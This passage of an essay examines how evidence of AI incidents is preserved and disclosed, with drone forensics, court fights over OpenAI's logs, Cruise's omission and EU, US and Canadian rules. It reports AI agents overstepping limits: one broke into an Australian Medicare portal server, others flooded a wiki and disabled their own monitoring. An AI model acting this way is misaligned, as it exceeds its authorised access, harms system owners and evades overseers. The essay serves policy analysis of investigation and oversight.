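DJI didn't publish its log formats. That slowed investigators but didn't stop them, because they had the files. Once Clark and colleagues had written their decoding tool, any laboratory could use it on the same drone model. But an investigator studying a hosted AI model has no file to decode, and when a provider agrees to share evidence with one investigator, the next one has to ask again.

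Providers usually justify withholding evidence by calling it a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but the owner can safely show it to a few people who are bound to keep it confidential, and courts have long handled secret formulas and source code this way. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to attach conditions to disclosure, but not to refuse it altogether.

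The case for withholding evidence is much stronger for some kinds than for others. Weights are the most sensitive, because anyone who copies the file has the product, and nobody can undo a leak. But investigators seldom need their own copy. They can test whether the hidden instruction caused the deletion by running the right version of the model with and without that instruction, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. They could compare hashes to check whether two versions are identical without learning anything else about either.

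The case for withholding a system prompt is weaker. The prompt may be only a few pages long, and it is often direct evidence of what somebody told the system to do. If the advisory firm's instructions limited the assistant to approved products, a client who bought a fraudulent one clearly needs to see those instructions. Training data is harder to share because it can be commercially valuable and also contain personal information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the most revealing evidence may be confidential for both reasons and that investigators must balance access against confidentiality, but they don't propose a method.

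### Twenty million other people's conversations

A provider's logs mix the conversation relevant to an investigation with millions of unrelated ones. The most informative dispute over such logs arose when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for its users.

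In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs of conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, and the dispute shifted to which logs it had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, but later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sampled conversations had nothing to do with the case.

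Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges thought conversations without copied articles were also relevant, since they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. They accepted that users had a privacy interest, but considered it sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who could see the material.

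Other users' privacy is therefore not an absolute bar to disclosure, at least in an American civil case. But a random sample of logs suits a copyright claim better than an incident investigation, because the publishers were looking for a pattern, while an investigator usually wants one particular conversation. If OpenAI had at least ten billion logs, any given conversation had at most a one in 500 chance of being in the sample of 20 million.

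Removing identifying details can also remove the evidence. In the case of the missing drawings, the Telegram header with the older partner's account number connected the request to a person. A better order for an incident would cover far fewer records and redact less of each. It might cover everything from one account on one morning, for example. Often the account holder is the injured party and will agree to the disclosure.

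That doesn't work if the harm is spread across many users. To find out whether the advisory firm's assistant steered all the firm's clients towards the same product, somebody has to read the conversations of clients who never complained. A sample of conversations with the names removed would then be roughly the right thing to share.

### Records that nobody kept

OpenAI told its customers in June 2025 that the preservation order didn't affect businesses with a zero data retention agreement. Under such an agreement, the provider processes a request and returns the answer without storing either. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but after an incident the provider has no log to share, even under a court order.

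Short retention periods can also leave investigators without evidence. Suppose a deployer's agent causes harm, the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, and the victim finds out after seven weeks. Even if the provider is willing to help, it no longer has any logs of the incident to share.

The deployer then has the only remaining copy, if it made one. A company that signs a zero-retention agreement would be wise to save the context windows and tool results itself, encrypted and with strict rules about who can open them. The provider would still retain none of the clients' data, and the company could explain what its agent did.

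A company that expects to be sued may see an advantage in keeping no logs, and can describe the policy as a privacy measure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list logging practices that suppress useful traces among the ways an adversary could frustrate an investigation. Outsiders can have difficulty telling such a practice from sincere concern for users.

### Details that would help an attacker

A full incident report may contain the hidden instruction that the agent wrongly followed or the weakness that gave it access to a server. Publishing either could cause another incident. This is a serious objection to publishing full reports, but it justifies withholding less than companies sometimes want to withhold.

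The risk that details will help attackers is a reason not to publish them, but the owner of the server needs them more than anyone, because they can't repair a weakness they don't know about. Describing a flaw in a website usually does little harm once the owner has fixed it. A weakness in a model may last for years, because training the model to resist one version of an instruction doesn't necessarily make it resist a reworded one. A provider therefore has better grounds for keeping those details confidential for longer. The provider could still say publicly that an email contained a hidden instruction and that the agent obeyed it.

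### When the company investigates itself

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all of it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. At those meetings, Cruise's staff played the video and didn't mention the dragging. They apparently expected officials to see it for themselves, but connection problems may have prevented some from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023.

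Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal vehicle regulator. In September 2024, it agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In November, it admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to hide the video. Some scepticism is reasonable, since Cruise was paying the firm. But even if the firm was right, the case shows a limit of forensic procedure. Nobody had tampered with the recording, and its hash would have matched. The officials went wrong by accepting a screening instead of a copy. If they had treated the meeting as an acquisition and left with the file, they could have watched the last few seconds repeatedly.

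OpenAI now publishes some of its own cases. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developer or user didn't intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to raise such problems. A month later OpenAI added four cases involving financial, medical and government data, and by then it had published 19 in total. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the four as critical but had found or disclosed them only months after they happened.

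These reports are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they can't show how often, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI decides what to look for and which cases qualify. Only OpenAI knows what it searched and which cases it excluded.

Outsiders found one of the larger episodes without OpenAI's help. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Fortune (2026) adds that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and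 shut the agents down. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

The researchers succeeded because the agents had written on a public site that kept its own history. If the agents had posted to a private forum, the moderators' deletions might have removed most of the evidence. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment. That is a fair reason for not disclosing an incident publicly, but a less convincing one for not contacting a site's owner.

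A provider can bring in outside experts but may decide what they see. After an earlier breach, of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks, to examine it. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the researchers couldn't vouch for anything outside that scope.

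Other providers also ask the public to rely on searches the providers ran themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The statement may well be true, but before giving it much weight, the committee would need to know which transcripts Anthropic searched, what it searched for, and how far back the transcripts went.

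### The Medicare breach

The incident that led to that hearing is the best example so far of how evidence moves between a provider and an outsider. On 23 November 2026, Australia's Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Information Age built a timeline from them.

The agent was internal, not ChatGPT or any other public product, and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. While researching medical spending, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

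| Date in eastern Australia | Days since the break-in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | 0 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | 54 | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | 84 | The agency's security team sees the email in a daily sweep |
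| 14 September | 87 | The team begins checking the vulnerability, with repairs also under way |
| 15 September | 88 | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies have all heard |
| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face incident. According to the company's email, the model had found that the server ran commands submitted through the public reporting page, even without a login. It had read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. OpenAI also offered to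 brief the agency's security teams.

OpenAI sent its email to the kind of inbox that security researchers normally use to report flaws in other people's websites, which was understandable because the email described a "security vulnerability". But it was an odd choice, because those researchers are usually outsiders trying to help, and OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw to get in. Staff had to check whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it nearly five days after the email arrived. The email might have reached someone senior sooner if it had opened by saying there had been an intrusion on 19 June.

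Albanese objected to both the delay and the method. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister also ordered a review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that should be referred to the federal police. Kobie (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* saying the company was giving the affected organisations technical information for their investigations. On 28 September, OpenAI published an apology that covered several Australian government websites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before the parliamentary committee on 6 October.

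The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review. Its report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, finds that AI developers can see more of their models' behaviour and emerging risks than anyone else, and recommends considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. It describes OpenAI's cooperation as constructive once the company had made contact, but judges the timing and method of its first disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but at first released them without the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

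PM&C also criticises the government. Officials had good procedures for malicious attacks, but these weren't designed for recognising an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure whether it was new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. Services Australia helped run the review, so the government, too, was partly investigating itself.

The date is one of several points that remain in dispute or at first appeared to be. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that Albanese gave it as 18 June, while the timeline puts the break-in on 19 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, since 4 a.m. in Canberra was 11 a.m. the previous day in California. This also explains why Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counted one day more than the table does.

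A more important dispute is whether the agent changed anything on the server. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server. In September, Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account didn't confirm this and that a forensic investigation was still under way. The email largely settles the dispute, because two weeks before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had told the agency that the model had created a test file. It is still unclear whether the model created any other files.

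The email makes it hard to defend Novaknown's further claim that "hack" is too strong a word because the portal exists to give anonymous visitors health statistics. Anyone may ask the portal for a table of figures, but the agent made the server run instructions and read its internal files. Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patient records, which is reassuring only to the extent that their logs would have shown it.

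### What a drone-style procedure would have changed

A drone crash is easy to notice. The towpath officers had a damaged aircraft, an injured cyclist and a procedure to follow. Services Australia's website kept working after the break-in, so there was no scene to secure. Nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 days, so a forensic procedure at the agency would have made no difference during that time.

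The rule of preserving first and working out the details later could have made a large difference after 12 August. If OpenAI had followed it, it would have saved the agent's full run, hashed it, and asked the agency that day to keep its server logs. If the agency's server deleted logs after 60 days, a warning on 12 August would have left six days to copy them, but by 10 September they would have been gone for more than three weeks. With a 90-day limit, the logs would have survived until 17 September, two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability.

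A drone examiner would also have copied the server before anyone repaired it. The agency's staff had good reason to hurry, because anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. But they could have taken the service offline and copied the disk before starting repairs, since a statistics website can be down for an afternoon without much harm.

The examiner could then have checked OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of anything worse by comparing two independent records, as with the aircraft and the tablet. OpenAI's record of the run should contain every command the agent sent, and the server should contain the test file and its creation time. If the test file were the only file from those hours that the server's ordinary activity couldn't explain, OpenAI's account would be much stronger. A second unexplained file, absent from OpenAI's record, would mean that the record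 was incomplete or that somebody else had used the same flaw.

INTERPOL's framework also doesn't require officers at the scene to know whether they are dealing with a crime. They make the drone safe and preserve it in either case. Australian officials spent part of September unsure what sort of event they were dealing with. A procedure that starts the same way for an attack, an accident and an agent that exceeded its instructions would have let them preserve the evidence while they decided.

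AI providers could also adopt a version of Remote ID. If OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to everything its agents sent, the agency could have searched its logs for that identifier and asked about those requests. The network would have to add it, because an agent looking for a way around a restriction might leave it out. The identifier would have made the right log entries much easier to find in September, though it wouldn't have raised the alarm in June.

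OpenAI had the evidence and the agency's address, and could have written at any time in the 29 days between 12 August and the email, so no procedure would have removed that delay.

### Ways to share without giving everything away

Investigators could inspect the evidence on the provider's premises or on a machine the provider controls. They could read the logs and run the model, but couldn't take the weights away. This suits the experiments that matter most for finding a trigger, because investigators can edit the prompt and run it 30 times while somebody from the provider watches.

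In the publishers' case against OpenAI, the publishers' lawyers searched the company's training data on virtual machines that it supplied. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased their work from one of the machines, and that the recovered files had lost their names and folder structure. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. Under either account, the company being investigated controlled the machines that held the investigators' work. An inspection agreement should let investigators take away their own results, along with hashes of whatever they examined.

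Redacted disclosure is faster. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia the agent's commands and the server's replies on 12 August, leaving out the agent's reasoning and the details of OpenAI's training setup. The commands were addressed to the agency's server, so sharing them would probably not have revealed any secrets.

Redacting even one word changes the hash of the whole file, so the recipient can no longer check it against the original. The provider can avoid this by hashing each log entry separately as soon as the incident comes to light, then hashing the list of those hashes. It gives the list to the recipient, who can verify every entry the provider discloses and see how many are missing. The provider also needs to add random text to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one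 matched.

That would show the agency that OpenAI had left out, say, 40 entries, but not whether it had a good reason. After Cruise, few regulators will want to leave that judgement to the company. An independent person could read the 40 entries and check whether they contain only what OpenAI claims.

The same person or organisation might serve as a neutral custodian, keeping a sealed copy of the evidence until the parties agree, or a court decides, who may open it. This separates preserving the evidence from disclosing it, so a provider that needs three weeks to consult its lawyers could still deposit its record of the run on the first day. Nobody could then accuse it of editing the file in the meantime.

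A custodian with copies of many companies' logs would be an attractive target for thieves, and more so if it also held model weights. If it depended on providers for its income, it might also be reluctant to displease them. The custodian could instead receive only a hash of each day's logs from each provider, which reveals nothing about their contents and takes almost no space to store. If a provider exported a log three months later, anyone could check it against the hash to see whether it had changed. The hash wouldn't show that the log was complete when the provider made it, so investigators would still need the other side's records.

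A combination would work best for most outsiders. For the Medicare breach, that might have been a daily hash from June, a sealed copy of the run in August, immediate release of the commands to the agency, and a supervised inspection for anyone who needed to know why the agent had looked for another way in. It would also have been cheap compared with the search that found the incident. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day.

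## What the law makes companies record, keep and hand over

None of those arrangements starts unless the provider agrees. The towpath officers didn't need the pilot's agreement because they had his drone. Investigators don't have a hosted model in their possession, so the law has to secure the evidence for them. It would need to require someone to keep a record, prevent anyone from changing it, ensure that investigators are told when something has happened, and give them the record. Legislators have so far concentrated on making sure investigators are told.

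### The aviation yardstick

US aviation law requires airlines to record, keep and hand over evidence. Airliners must carry flight recorders. Under Part 830 of the National Transportation Safety Board's regulations, the operator must notify the Board immediately of an accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. It must preserve the wreckage and the records of the flight and the aircraft's maintenance until the Board takes custody of them or releases them. Before then, people may move the wreckage only to rescue someone, protect it from further damage or protect the public, and they should photograph or sketch it first if they can. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the accident. Board staff can enter the site and inspect related records.

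Much of this also applies to drones flown for work. If the towpath accident had happened in the United States while the pilot was filming for a client, he would have had to notify the NTSB at once and leave the drone as it was, because a broken wrist counts as a serious injury. The Federal Aviation Administration separately requires a report within ten days if a small commercial drone seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property.

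But no rule requires a small drone to carry a flight recorder. Investigators had a log to solve the towpath case with only because DJI chose to build in a recorder. So even in drone cases, the law helps investigators less than it seems to, and they depend on the manufacturer's design decision as well as on having the drone.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt to impose similar duties on AI. Most of its record-keeping rules cover only high-risk systems. These are safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

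*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result.

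For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out what is relevant. Someone investigating a hiring assistant would want the context window and the exact model version, but Article 12 mentions neither. Technical standards should eventually fill in these details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one standard, on quality management.

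Even a thorough technical log may not be enough to explain an incident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual entries (inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors) don't explain many failures in people's work with AI, because those failures come from confusion over delegation and oversight. In the Tempe case, too, the car's data didn't show why nobody had caught the software's mistake.

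Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. That would have covered the 83 days OpenAI took to warn Services Australia. Both duties apply only to logs the company controls, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can set a different period.

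The Act's definition of a provider creates another gap. A firm that builds a hiring assistant on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, so it has to keep the logs it controls. The company running the model may have the full reasoning trace and its own serving logs, but Articles 12 and 19 don't apply to it as a model supplier. The Act does require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply, so the firm could insist on those logs in the contract.

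Many harmful incidents would fall outside these rules. The architects' agent certainly isn't high-risk, and the advisory firm's assistant probably isn't either, because the list of sensitive uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice.

### The bar on altering the system

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* contains the duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that its system was the cause, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limit is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident. This falls to ten days for a death and two for a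 widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the authorities. That order makes sense if the priority is to fix a dangerous fault. An investigator might prefer the opposite order, because telling the provider first gives the company with the most to lose time to prepare before the authorities find out.

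After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The investigation must not alter the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider has first informed the authorities. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to the ACPO principle against changing evidence, but Article 73 is much easier to satisfy. A police examiner must justify and record any change, whereas a provider only has to give notice. The article doesn't require the provider to save a copy of the system before changing it.

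The wording restricts investigations, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover an urgent repair or a scheduled update, although either could replace the model that caused the harm. A court might well reject that argument. The restriction also ordinarily binds only the provider, so a deployer that resets its agent's memory on the first morning probably doesn't breach it.

The aviation rule would be a better model because it preserves the evidence until investigators release it. It should also be easier to follow with software than with an aircraft. A wrecked aircraft is out of use while the NTSB examines it, but a company can archive the old model version and its logs, then repair the running service the same day.

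### What applies today

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and log retention for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and log retention for safety parts of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
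| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Incident duties for the largest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the date when Article 73's reporting duty took effect, but it postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk. On the most natural reading, the duty has applied since August to a category that does not yet contain any systems. National authorities received their enforcement powers on the same day, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin in practice only where a member state has set up its authority.

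Older systems may remain exempt for longer. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. A company could therefore launch a hiring assistant in November 2027 and run it for years without these logging or reporting duties. Lawyers will presumably argue over whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design, which would bring the system under the rules.

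### The largest models

The duties with the most force today apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Commission has been able to demand information and access to models since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

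Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, or show it another way. The code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is much more specific than Article 55. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

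By then the report must include a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Ezell and colleagues want similar information in an incident report. Some of these analyses will be educated guesses, because nobody can yet reliably trace an output to its cause inside the model. The code allows for this, since companies provide the information "to the best of their knowledge".

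act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains why the Commission wants companies to track information before anything goes wrong: signs of a developing incident are scattered and may be overwritten by the time the provider notices. The same reasoning lies behind the order of volatility. Signatories must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, but the commitment doesn't expressly require them to keep the model version involved, so an investigator in the fourth year might have an excellent file on a model that no longer exists.

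The reports also go only to officials. If an agent broke into a European agency's server and the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the model's provider would have to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The incident-reporting commitment wouldn't require the provider to tell the agency.

### Officials who can enter and copy

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the powers most similar to an investigator's power to seize a drone. They cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as systems that banks provide. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. It can also order the company to provide access to a system and explain it,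 or to keep any data needed to judge whether the company complied with the Act. Companies that refuse an inspection may have to pay up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay.

An official with such an order could move from black-box to nearly white-box access, in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms. The retention order may be more useful in the first week, because it could preserve the old model before anyone has agreed on who should examine it.

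However, the Office may use what it collects only to check compliance with the Act, so a client who lost money couldn't count on getting the file for a lawsuit. The Office's right of entry also stops at the EU's borders. If the servers are in Texas, it depends on remote access and the threat of fines. When another company deploys the system, a national authority supervises that company. The provider's and deployer's records could therefore end up with different officials, who would have to cooperate to compare them.

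### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
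- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An agent that sends one customer's savings to a fraudster falls far below this threshold. OpenAI's coding agents that disabled their own monitoring come closer only if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the company is the first to judge whether it did.

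The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the report through a records request.

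New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Neither law requires a developer to preserve a model or its logs after an incident, and neither creates a right of inspection like the AI Office's. California does require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, which could show an investigator what a company had promised to do. The states' attorneys general can sue and have general powers to demand documents, but the provider may have routinely deleted the logs before they use those powers.

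Federal law could also pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order can't cancel either statute by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### What Canadian regulators obtained from OpenAI

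Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts finished a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2026. They examined whether the company had handled personal information lawfully in developing and running ChatGPT. The federal commissioner can compel documents and testimony, but the investigation is a better guide than legal powers to what a regulator will actually get.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators relied in particular on long written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers and on interviews with its employees. This evidence included descriptions of the company's privacy measures and the results of its own evaluations. The regulators also tested the models. The overview does not mention a search of OpenAI's premises or an independent examination of the models'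 weights or training data.

The regulators still found that more than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from publicly accessible sources, and that OpenAI had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information. The company had checked its models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history, but had never assessed the general accuracy of their statements about individuals. The regulators also used ChatGPT themselves and found that its warnings about errors weren't prominent enough. Documents and outside testing are well suited to questions like these, but they would have been much less useful to an investigator who needed to know why a model gave one person one harmful answer.

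The investigation concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, before the report appeared. The federal commissioner counted this in OpenAI's favour because it ended the use of data that the company had collected too broadly, but an incident investigator would regard it as a loss of evidence.

Privacy law can therefore conflict with the need to preserve evidence. The Canadian regulators pressed OpenAI to limit how long it kept training data, and OpenAI agreed to new controls on the old datasets it retains as a historical benchmark. A future incident law could use a similar compromise, requiring companies to seal off the old data and model from ordinary use and give only investigators access.

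OpenAI disputed most of the findings but promised to make further changes and to send quarterly reports with supporting evidence until it has made them. The federal office considered the complaint conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia held that OpenAI could not obtain the consent their laws require for scraped data, and Quebec left the issues of consent and retention unresolved. The four regulators had worked from the same evidence, so their disagreement was mainly about law, and better access to the model wouldn't have removed it.

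### Proposals from late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training.

The evaluators are the most relevant part for investigators. Because they would already be inside the company, they could ask it to save an agent's run on the day staff found a problem, even if the victim didn't yet know about it. That would help only if the evaluators could see internal incidents and report them without the company's permission. They might also grow too close to the company, which is a familiar worry about the NTSB's party system.

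Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that established companies would shape rules that only they can afford to follow. It has some force against expensive testing and approvals, particularly when the head of one of those companies makes the proposal. It is weaker against a duty to keep the logs and the old model after a serious incident, because complying would cost a small developer little unless an incident occurred.

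Australia's government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it. The agent responsible for the breach was an American company's internal system, so a law that applied only to products sold in Australia might not cover a similar incident. Parliament could instead base the duty on where the harm occurs, but enforcing it would still depend on the company having staff, customers or assets in Australia.

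The law could also require too much reporting. If companies had to report every failed agent task, officials would spend their time sorting trivial reports, and companies might look less carefully for problems they would have to disclose. Setting a low threshold for preserving records and a high one for reporting would avoid most of this. A company would keep its records of the run whenever an agent entered a system without permission, but report the incident to the regulator only if the harm was serious. In either case, it should tell the owner of the system the agent entered, which the AI incident rules below don't require.

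| Rules | Record | Preserve after an incident | Report | Disclose to officials | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Flight recorders | Wreckage and records, until the NTSB releases them | NTSB, immediately | NTSB can enter and inspect | The NTSB can't order safety changes |
| US drones flown for work | Remote ID broadcast, for most | As for airliners, after a serious injury | NTSB immediately; FAA within ten days | NTSB can enter and inspect | No flight recorder required |
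| EU high-risk systems | Automatic logs, from December 2027 | Logs for six months; notice before an investigation alters the system | Authority, within 2 to 15 days | Inspection, copying and retention orders, where the AI Office is responsible | Most duties postponed; no duty to archive the model |
| EU largest models | Continuous tracking of incident information | Documentation for five years, under the code | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission can demand information and model access | No express duty to keep the version involved |
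| California SB 53 | No logging duty | Unredacted safety documents for five years | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | General legal powers only | Very high threshold; logs may disappear |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No logging duty | No order to freeze models or logs | State, within 72 hours | No inspection regime like the EU's | Very high threshold; logs may disappear |
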